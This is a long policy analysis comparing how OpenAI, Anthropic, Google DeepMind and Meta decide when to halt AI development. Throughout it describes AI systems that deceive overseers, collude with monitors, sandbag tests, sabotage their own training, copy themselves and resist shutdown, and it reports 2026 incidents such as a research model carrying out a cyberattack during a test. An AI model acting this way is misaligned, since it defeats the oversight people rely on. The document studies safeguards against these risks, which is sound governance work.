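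One research category is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. If a model has this ability and has also reached High or Critical in a tracked area, OpenAI requires a report on the safeguards against misalignment. This partly answers AI Lab Watch's first objection, since the tracked area could be biology or self-improvement. But a report is a much weaker response than a halt, and the July attack was close to the framework's example of this ability.

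Another research category is undermining safeguards, which includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the models that monitor an agent, and planting flaws in safety code. OpenAI would respond by making its case for the safeguards robust to whatever it has discovered. That is sensible if possible, but the framework does not say what happens if it isn't. For sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, OpenAI would either find a better way to test the model or assume a cautious upper limit for its abilities.

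Under OpenAI's framework, the response to autonomous replication is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI would then have to set thresholds and choose safeguards, possibly for a model that could already copy itself and resist being shut down.

Some models of this kind would trigger a halt anyway, because they would also be Critical in another area. A model that broke into computers to copy itself might well reach the cyber threshold. But OpenAI defines the replication category as severe harm that does not rely on any tracked capability. A model that earned money online and rented its own servers, as in METR's description of replication, could therefore not trigger a halt under any provision.

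OpenAI did not track these abilities in 2025 because it considered the scenarios for how they would cause harm not mature enough. That reason was more convincing before the incidents of 2026. The evidence still suggests that models are poor at surviving on their own, but it no longer supports treating long unsupervised attacks as a subject for future research.

### What the halt would cover

OpenAI does not define "further development". The phrase clearly includes continuing to train the Critical model. It may or may not include small experiments, training to correct a fault, or using the model to help build its successor.

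"Development" probably does not include ordinary internal use. The relevant section's title, "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", lists the two as separate activities. The section requires additional safeguards while a Critical model is in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, but it does not require staff to stop using the model. OpenAI could therefore stop training a model that automated AI research but continue to use it for research, if it judged the safeguards sufficient.

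The framework also has no rule for what to do with a checkpoint that has already crossed the threshold. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, interprets Critical as the level at which a company should stop training, ideally return to an earlier checkpoint and, if necessary, delete the model. OpenAI does not commit to rolling back or deleting the model, although these steps might matter more than stopping training if the model could design a pathogen.

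The wording of the condition for ending the halt is also weaker than it may seem. OpenAI has to stop "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Taken alone, this would let the company resume once it had specified those measures, even if it had not implemented them. But the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so the better reading is that OpenAI must also put the measures in place.

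On either reading, the halt is a stopgap. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out how to develop a Critical model safely, so it promised to stop development if a model became Critical before OpenAI had a standard for doing so. Once OpenAI has that standard and meets it, a model can become Critical without a pause in training.

Another question is whether the framework applies early enough. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and it covers agents used only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do. OpenAI also promises to assess a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. A research model the company never intends to release, like the one that carried out most of the July attack, is therefore covered only if somebody judges it a large enough advance or a serious enough risk. The company's Safety Advisory Group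 decides unclear cases.

### Who can change the response

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews test results and safeguards. It can recommend going ahead, testing further or adding protections. Under the framework, it should prefer the measures that disrupt the company least.

The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. But the directors would have to be willing to overrule a chief executive about a technical judgement, perhaps at great cost to the company. OpenAI doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree before it continues.

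The marginal risk clause also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards under certain conditions if a competitor's are weaker. It applies to both High and Critical systems. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced version 2, describes a competitor that releases such a system, but the framework itself also covers a competitor that develops one without releasing it.

The clause also covers Critical systems, so OpenAI could in principle use it to shorten a halt. That would be more reasonable for misuse, because a competitor's unprotected model already makes OpenAI's restrictions less useful.

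Misalignment risks, by contrast, add up across models. Suppose a competitor's poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and OpenAI's model would independently have the same chance without better safeguards. Running both would raise the total risk to almost 2%. If OpenAI strictly applied the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, it would therefore have to rule out most adjustments for misalignment, but it would be applying the condition to itself.

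Competitors can also influence decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. This is part of the normal review, so the clause's requirement to announce an adjustment publicly does not apply.

### What changed after 2023

The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), separated the two responses more clearly, with one rule headed "Restricting deployment" and another headed "Restricting development". Under this framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was High or lower.

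These limits were the same for every category, so the principle that severity decides the response goes back to 2023. The categories and several details have since changed.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for deployment | Risk of Medium or lower after safeguards | Sufficient safeguards for any High model |
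| Condition for further development | Risk of High or lower after safeguards | Sufficient safeguards for any Critical model, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Model that can survive and copy itself | Critical, so the limit on development applied | Research category with no halt |
| Safety work during a halt | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Not mentioned | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

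OpenAI made its biggest cut to the autonomy criteria for halting development. In 2023 a model was Critical if it could survive and replicate with minimal instruction, copy its own weights out past the company's security, or do AI research without people. OpenAI kept only the last as a reason to halt. It also removed persuasion from the framework. Previously, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests was Critical. Version 2 leaves this danger to OpenAI's usage policies and rules for model behaviour.

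The 2023 limit also had a useful exception for "safety-enhancing development", which would have let OpenAI continue the training needed to make a Critical model safer. Under version 2, a literal halt would stop that training too. A company would probably not read the rule so literally, but it would then have to decide for itself, during a crisis, which training counted as a correction.

The first version also loosely defined development as activities that enhance the technology and deployment as releasing it for external impact. These definitions left the status of internal use unclear. An employee who asks a model to improve a training algorithm is probably doing development, but one who asks it to write a sales report is not.

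Version 2 does improve how OpenAI assesses safeguards. The 2023 framework measured the risk remaining after safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. If the model had learned to refuse dangerous requests, its score could fall even though the ability remained in its weights. OpenAI might then have continued development because of a safeguard that someone who stole the model could remove. In version 2, OpenAI calls this method flawed and promises to assess each safeguard separately.

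OpenAI also made its highest cyber threshold, Critical, easier to reach. Under the 2023 version, a model could meet it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". Version 2 narrows this to many well-defended critical systems. Under the older wording, a model could have become extremely dangerous before it met this criterion. A model could also reach Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack, and that criterion is almost identical in both versions.

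The 2023 framework gave an example of how a halt should work, in which staff discover a better way of prompting models and forecast that a model in training will become Critical for cybersecurity within six months. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has enough safeguards. Training stops before the model has the dangerous ability, as it would have to in order to protect against theft.

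OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, based on test results from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Astra already existed by then. OpenAI may have expected this result earlier, but the announcement suggests it had days of warning rather than months.

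Version 2 also gives little guidance for a model that may be Critical but has not clearly reached the threshold. OpenAI must start work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and it must add protections during development if it forecasts that a model will become Critical. Neither duty clearly requires OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI paused some of its work that August, but the framework left it considerable room to decide how much to pause.

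### The unfinished rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It appears not to have done so. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework and, in the same announcement, set out the safeguards that such capabilities require. The company may therefore have specified its Critical standard in a separate post instead of in the framework.

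Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023. In the meantime, it was adding alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and requiring stronger ones as it scaled up post-training.

Unlike the old thresholds, one of the new requirements depends on a model's general capability, so OpenAI does not first have to decide whether the danger belongs to biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. According to Constantin, OpenAI now has to monitor all reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Jakub Pachocki said monitoring was missing in July because the company had underestimated what the model could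 do. A broad trigger is less vulnerable to that kind of mistake.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It adds that OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this requirement. If OpenAI adopted the rule, training would need a justification from the start, whereas under version 2 training continues until a model reaches Critical.

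On 18 November, OpenAI described three stages of safeguards, with a safety review before each new stage. It was describing its practices, not issuing a new version of the framework.

| Stage | Main protections |
|---|---|
| Research, including training | Sandboxes with limited permissions, virtual machines, and network boundaries that keep models off the live internet |
| Internal deployment | Tests of alignment, blocking of unsafe actions, and close monitoring while staff use the model |
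| External deployment | Protection against both misuse and misalignment at scale |

For internal deployment, OpenAI focuses on stopping models from getting around security restrictions, taking data out of the company or sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. These dangers come mostly from the model itself and can arise whatever subject it is good at.

The three stages fill a gap in version 2, where only High cyber capability led to specific safeguards against misalignment inside the company. A self-improvement model would now undergo a review before staff began to use it. The external stage also covers misalignment, which fits OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour.

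But a review relies more on judgement at the time than a capability threshold does. The stages would constrain OpenAI more if it also published which results would make a model fail. They also depend on the company recognising when a model has moved from one stage to the next, which may be difficult if researchers use a checkpoint for real work while training continues.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. Although it has sections on loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is a tracked category in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, it is not the promised update. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

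The common limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed at the end of November are a suggestion for the whole industry, so they do not replace the framework either. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would prioritise monitorability, meaning how well people can track a model's behaviour. Such a threshold could stop development when a company lost the ability to oversee its models, even if nobody had yet shown that the models could build a weapon or automate research.

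## How Anthropic's policy draws the line

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it many times since. In the early versions, Anthropic promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026, the policy has specified more precisely where each danger arises, but Anthropic mostly commits to explaining its decisions and promises to halt development only in narrow circumstances.

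### Using a model and possessing one

Version 1 divided risks into those that came from using a model and those that came from merely possessing it. Anthropic called the first group deployment risks. They included misuse by customers and by Anthropic's own staff, and they determined when it could deploy a model. The second group, containment risks, determined when it could train one. The policy's two examples of containment risks were a model that a thief could use to make weapons of mass destruction and a model that escapes by itself during internal use.

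The policy sorted dangers by the stage at which they begin, so theft and escape were both reasons to stop training, even though theft leads to misuse and escape is a form of misalignment. Sorting by stage suits the difficult cases better than sorting by kind of danger.

Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, was a set of safeguards loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded at half the tasks in a test for early signs of autonomous replication.

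Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute rose fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. A model that passed the warning point just after one test would be at most four times beyond it at the next, still short of the danger point. Anthropic would pause training if the containment measures for the next level weren't ready, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

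Version 1 already covered some of the problems that arose in 2026. It required Anthropic to keep records of internal use of ASL-3 models, including reinforcement learning, for at least 30 days and to monitor them for unexpected attempts to act in the real world.

### When version 2 stopped training

Version 2, from October 2024, replaced the two groups of measures with Deployment Standards, aimed mainly at misuse by customers and employees, and Security Standards, aimed at theft and other unauthorised access. A model that escaped by itself no longer clearly fell under either set of standards. Anthropic also replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation.

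By May 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for weapons and two for automated research:

| Ability | Required safeguards |
|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| Substantially improves the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4 deployment and security, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
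| Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
| Dramatically accelerates AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

Anthropic's obligations depended on which safeguard was missing. If it lacked adequate deployment safeguards, it could use temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers. If those weren't enough, it had to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If it lacked adequate security, it could move the weights to an isolated network. If that failed, it had to delete them. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was adequate.

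Suppose a model could help novices make biological weapons. If Anthropic had strong security but weak classifiers, it would have to restrict that model but could keep training more capable ones. If its security was weak, it would have to pause training, even with strong classifiers. A footnote confirmed that meeting the security standard was enough for training to continue before the deployment safeguards were ready.

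This makes sense for weapons but fits automated research poorly. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it explained that the danger at the lower research threshold generally came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, not from theft. Yet the explicit rule for pausing training depended on protection against theft.

The written case about misaligned goals was more relevant, but version 2 was unclear about what would happen if Anthropic could not produce a convincing one. Under a general provision, the company would restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it had met the ASL-3 Required Safeguards. This provision might have covered the written case, since the policy listed it under that heading, but the detailed rules for a pause mentioned only security.

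Under Version 2 of the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out the danger from biological weapons.

### The four thresholds of version 3

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. For each threshold, the policy now gives two responses: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic sets them out as follows:

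| Threshold | Source of the harm | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | People using the company's products or stolen weights | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| New and far deadlier weapons | The same, but with more capable attackers | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
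| High-stakes sabotage | AI systems with extensive access, at first mostly inside AI companies | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves | Security research, comprehensive logs, alignment tests, better attempts to defeat its own safeguards, and published findings | Strong arguments covering all these sources |

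The two weapons rows cover the usual routes to misuse, which are the services Anthropic offers users (its "product surfaces") and theft of the weights. But in the second row, the company plans much less than it recommends. A state might steal a model that can help design a new pathogen, and Anthropic does not promise to have security that would stop the theft, or to halt development if it lacks that security.

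The sabotage row is the policy's clearest statement of a risk that withholding a product would not remove. It covers systems that could manipulate their successors' training or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic recommends restricting what models can access, reviewing their code, monitoring them, and gathering evidence that they lack the ability or tendency to commit sabotage. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee that it will.

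The automated research row combines the other rows and adds people inside the company, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic is least confident about this row. It expects to lead the industry in safety practices but does not guarantee how safe such advanced AI would be.

Anthropic does not say in any of its four plans that it will stop training a model, or stop using it internally, if the safeguards prove inadequate. Its policy identifies where each danger lies but does not require a halt for any of them. OpenAI, by contrast, promises a halt at every Critical threshold in its framework but says much less about where the harm would come from.

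The table also has no row for cyberattacks. The earlier policy listed them as a danger to investigate but set no threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, notes that version 3 dropped the reference. The omission helps explain why the policy did not require the restrictions on Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has since revised the policy twice more. Version 3.2, in April, strengthened outside oversight, and version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new weapons to track the danger more closely. It is the latest version on Anthropic's list as updated on 26 May 2026.

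### Why Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations

Anthropic explains the split as a response to a collective action problem, because the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

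Anthropic gave three more specific reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. RAND, for instance, considered its fifth level of security currently impossible without help from national security agencies.

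The first reason undermines the original plan to use a pause to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic could justify its own precautions with this evidence, but would have had difficulty convincing anyone else to stop.

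The collective-action argument is plausible, but its strength depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a careless competitor's has an independent 3% chance. The total risk is just under 4%. If the careful company pauses its work and shuts down the model, only the competitor's risk remains. Pausing then makes the world less safe only if it raises that risk by more than about one percentage point.

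If the careful company's own model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a pause would have to raise the risk from other developers by almost ten percentage points to be the more dangerous choice. The argument against pausing therefore weakens as the company's own model becomes more dangerous, which is when a halt matters most. It is also weaker for a short pause, because a company is unlikely to lose its influence in a few weeks.

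One argument for Anthropic's policy is that a company that falls behind may lose influence for years, which could affect many later models. A pause may also achieve little beyond a delay if a competitor soon builds an equally dangerous model. As with OpenAI's clause about competitors, this reasoning is more persuasive for misuse than for misalignment.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The policy's appendix about competitors still contains promises to delay development. They apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross the automated research threshold. They would not apply to a model that could help design a new pathogen but could not automate research.

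| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments | Delay development and deployment until Anthropic matches or exceeds the competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell |
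| A competitor is close and cannot make strong safety arguments | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell which situation applies | Use its best judgement |

The first two rows cover development as well as deployment, so they could require a halt to development. But like OpenAI's framework, the policy does not make clear whether halting development would also stop staff from using finished models for research.

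The third row describes the situation that motivated the rewrite, which a single careless competitor can create. The fourth may be the most common, since companies know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Under version 2, doubt about a model's abilities was a reason to add safeguards. Now, no promise clearly applies when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors.

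This could matter soon because, by November 2026, METR's findings put Anthropic at or near the research threshold. OpenAI also reported automating a good deal of research, so Anthropic would have struggled to show that no competitor was close. To trigger the second promise, it would have needed strong evidence about the safety of every close competitor.

Conditional promises work better if companies can check one another. Suppose each of three companies would delay if it knew that the other two had strong safeguards. All three might be willing, but none would be bound to delay if they kept the evidence about their safeguards private. Outside assessors with access to all three could solve that problem, but not that of a fourth company that refused to take part.

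Anthropic separately promises that if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. In November, it delayed pretraining its next model.

### What Anthropic has to explain

Under version 3, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes how Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards. It must then state the overall risk and, if Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk, explain why.

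The reports cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significant risks beyond those in earlier reports. They must also include any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, so outsiders will at least learn something about such a model even if it never becomes a product.

The public may learn about a qualifying model late. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy gave the company 30 days after deciding that a model qualified to publish a discussion of it, and version 3.3 revised the approach to updates between reports. Staff can use the model in the meantime. The next full report must then review whether the decision to deploy it internally looks reasonable in hindsight. Reports do not have to cover a model still in training until Anthropic deploys it, although much of the misbehaviour at OpenAI in 2026 happened in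 training and tests.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report and any plans that depend on it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must then describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder for executives to use competitors as an excuse.

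Version 3.1 required outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and left out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic strengthened this in version 3.2 by letting the trust request a review and approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a training run.

Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards. The company says the goals are not firm commitments, but it will report whether it has met them. By April it had met two goals, including one to launch ambitious security research projects. It then replaced them with more detailed goals. A roadmap can show progress, but it does not require the company to wait until the work is finished.

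### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning a promise to pause when it rewrote its policy. Williams and Freund were initially negative about the rewrite for this reason, but became more positive after studying it. They read the promise as having always been conditional, because an escape clause in the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

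That is true of version 2 but much less true of version 1. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state pursuing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It also expressly refused to use the danger from other companies' models to justify the danger from its own. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote in response to the British government's interest in such policies, said that Anthropic was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable feature.

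Critics are therefore right that Anthropic made a promise and later dropped it. Anthropic weakened the promise in 2024 with the broad escape clause, in a footnote that many people seem to have missed, and removed most of what remained in the 2026 rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, describes the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause as its biggest change, according to Williams and Freund.

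Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, but it no longer promises unilaterally to build security against theft by states, or to write the case about misaligned goals that version 2 required at the lower research threshold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from demanding future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less, whereas it now starts from modest ones and raises them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

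They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic still largely judges its own work. Anthropic would have faced scrutiny for breaking a public promise that it may not face for reporting high risk. A pause could also have shown governments that the danger was serious.

The main defence is that a promise nobody expects a company to keep does little good and may do harm. Reaching a higher threshold under the old policy could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to conclude that its models had not reached one. Without those consequences, it can describe the risk more honestly. Williams and Freund see three options and prefer the last: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why.

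Anthropic could also have kept a narrower promise, such as a halt of fixed length after evidence that a model had sabotaged its own training or safety tests. Such a halt would have set Anthropic back far less than an open-ended pause, and it would have addressed the danger that restrictions on customers do least to prevent. The promise would still have needed a clear definition of sabotage, and competitors might have gained a few weeks.

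Anthropic could have dropped even a narrower promise, because it can change the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Version 2 said that Anthropic would publish a new version before it took effect, but version 3.1 allows publication on the day the new version takes effect.

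## How Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers draw the line

Google's framework is more explicit than OpenAI's or Anthropic's in tying safeguards to the stage at which each danger arises. If people could misuse a model to cause severe harm, Google needs safeguards before releasing it. If the model itself might undermine human control, Google also needs safeguards before its own staff use the model for sensitive work. In either case, Google can keep training the model. Meta, by contrast, once promised to stop development over risks that came entirely from misuse.

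### Google's safeguards for internal use

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, treated misuse, automated research and misalignment as separate risks. The section on misalignment was only illustrative, so the framework set no conditions for a model that might be misaligned. Version 3.1, from April 2026, which Google DeepMind lists as the latest, combines misalignment with automated research and sets conditions for both.

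The framework has two kinds of threshold. At a critical capability level, a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. At a tracked capability level, which is new in version 3.1, the harm would be significant but not severe. These are Google's main requirements:

| What the model can do | Before external release | Before internal use | Before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people cause severe harm with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Safeguards against misuse, and a safety case | Normal staff controls | Adequate security, normally level 2+ |
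| Understand its situation and get around basic oversight (tracked level) | Safeguards against misalignment, or evidence that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies | The same, for high-risk uses | Adequate security |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and a safety case | The same, for high-risk uses | Adequate security, normally level 3 |
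| Automate the work of any team that improves AI | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and a safety case | The same, for high-risk uses | Adequate security, normally level 4 |

The security levels follow RAND's scale. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states.

Google says the safeguards differ because of "differences in which deployment could lead to severe harm". A model that substantially sped up AI progress would need a safety case before Google used it to automate research. OpenAI lists only security controls for a model that reaches its High threshold for self-improvement, although Google's threshold is probably harder to reach.

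Version 3.0 required a safety case only for large-scale internal use. Version 3.1 instead requires one, at any scale, for uses that could enable severe harm, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. The rule now applies if five engineers use a model to rewrite Google's security software, though it might not have before. But it may no longer apply if 10,000 employees use the model for ordinary programming. Losing that coverage matters because Anthropic's incidents with Mythos Preview happened during ordinary internal work.

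Google also considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. This seems optimistic, because in May 2026, a month after publishing version 3.1, Google DeepMind was planning to require two people to approve access to model weights but had not yet done so.

### What could stop training at Google

Google makes only security a condition for further training, and it can meet that condition in several ways. It can reach the recommended security level, decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, or judge its security adequate because it matches that of other models with similar capabilities. If every developer had equally weak security, each could cite the others to justify its own. Google does not say outright that it would stop training if it met none of these conditions, though that is the natural reading.

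Google defines internal deployment as releasing a model to employees for internal use, so a test or a reinforcement learning run probably doesn't count. Google says it applies safety measures during training too, but it sets no standard for those measures. Google's framework would therefore have done little to prevent an incident like OpenAI's in July 2026, which happened in a test.

Google could not sensibly require every safeguard before training, because its safeguards include alignment training, the kind of correction that GPT-6.1 Astra needed. But Google exempts all training, including training that makes a model more capable without making it safer.

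Google also dropped its highest level for misalignment. In version 3.0, this level described a model that might undermine human control even while Google monitored its reasoning, and Google's only planned response was more research. Version 3.1 keeps the lower level only as a tracked capability, which doesn't require a safety case. A model that could evade its monitors but not speed up AI research would therefore never reach a critical level for misalignment.

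Google planned to give trusted defenders and its own teams a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails while other users waited, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. This fits a framework that requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment and allows lighter ones for small deployments.

Google's engineers were using Argon for debugging and designing algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. In one demonstration, a team of Argon agents analysed Google's data centres and made changes that saved memory. Some of this work is close to Google's own examples of high-risk uses, so it matters how the company classifies it.

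Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse and loss of control separately. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was starting to automate some parts of the work. Based on that finding, Argon would not have reached Google's threshold for speeding up AI progress.

### Meta's promise to stop

In 2025, Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta said, "we will stop development", and only a small number of experts would keep access. At the level below, Meta would limit internal access and not release the model until it had reduced the risk, Tom's Guide reported in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*.

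Meta's promise to halt development over misuse is an example of the exception for theft, so it doesn't undermine the argument that limiting access is enough for misuse in general. The promise applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and such a model would need unusually strict protection against theft. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier framework in April 2026, explains why that protection would stop development. Meta would have to restrict the model's weights to very few people, and active development requires a larger team.

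The new version no longer contains the promise in those words. According to its change log, the response to a critical model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta still called the new version "more rigorous", which is partly true. More models should need safeguards, because the new version adds loss of control as a risk and a model can now reach the High threshold by being a material factor in a catastrophe, even if it isn't an essential one.

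Meta's response has also changed less than the labels suggest. Meta previously promised to stop development only if it could not reduce the risk. Under the new version, it can continue developing a critical model only after it has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so it would have to pause until then. This requirement is clearer than the corresponding sentence in OpenAI's framework.

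But Meta's summary table is looser and allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not make at the High level. Under commercial pressure, the company could cite either phrase to justify continuing development. It is also hard to see how Meta could "develop with mitigations" if protecting the weights leaves too few people to do the work.

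### How Meta treats loss of control

Meta expects catastrophes from cyberattacks and weapons to come mostly from people misusing models it has released. But it considers loss of control about equally likely in any type of deployment, including internal use.

Meta's responses are the same for every risk, however. It requires safeguards before deployment at High, and also before further development at Critical. Since Meta counts internal use as deployment, a model at High for loss of control should need safeguards before employees can use it. But Meta adds that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment, so there could be exceptions. It also plans to assess the dangers of internal use regularly and send summaries to the authorities where appropriate.

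Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. A model moves to the second stage if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a person at least two hours, or can carry out a conflicting task without doing much worse at its assigned one. Meta then uses more realistic tests to find out whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer, or change its behaviour to deceive evaluators and monitors without being caught.

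The second stage also covers the speed of AI progress. Meta suggests that progress is accelerating substantially if models repeatedly reach the top of new benchmarks in several fields within six months of the benchmarks' release. Outsiders could check this more easily than OpenAI's fivefold measure, but models might also master easy benchmarks quickly without any acceleration.

Meta also considers how a model tends to behave. For example, it would accept a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. These standards are low for a model that may be able to deceive its monitors. Meta says it may revise them and will also consider other evidence.

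Meta has not yet set a threshold for a model that copies its own weights out of the company, acquires money and computers, or replicates itself. It lists these as possible threats that need more research. Under Meta's framework, as under OpenAI's, autonomous replication alone would therefore not clearly lead to a halt in development.

### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and smaller developers

Microsoft's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, which includes automated AI research. According to METR, Microsoft rates each ability as low, medium, high or critical, and uses the rating for "informing decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment". Microsoft rates automated research on the same scale as help with weapons, so it has to judge which response suits each danger.

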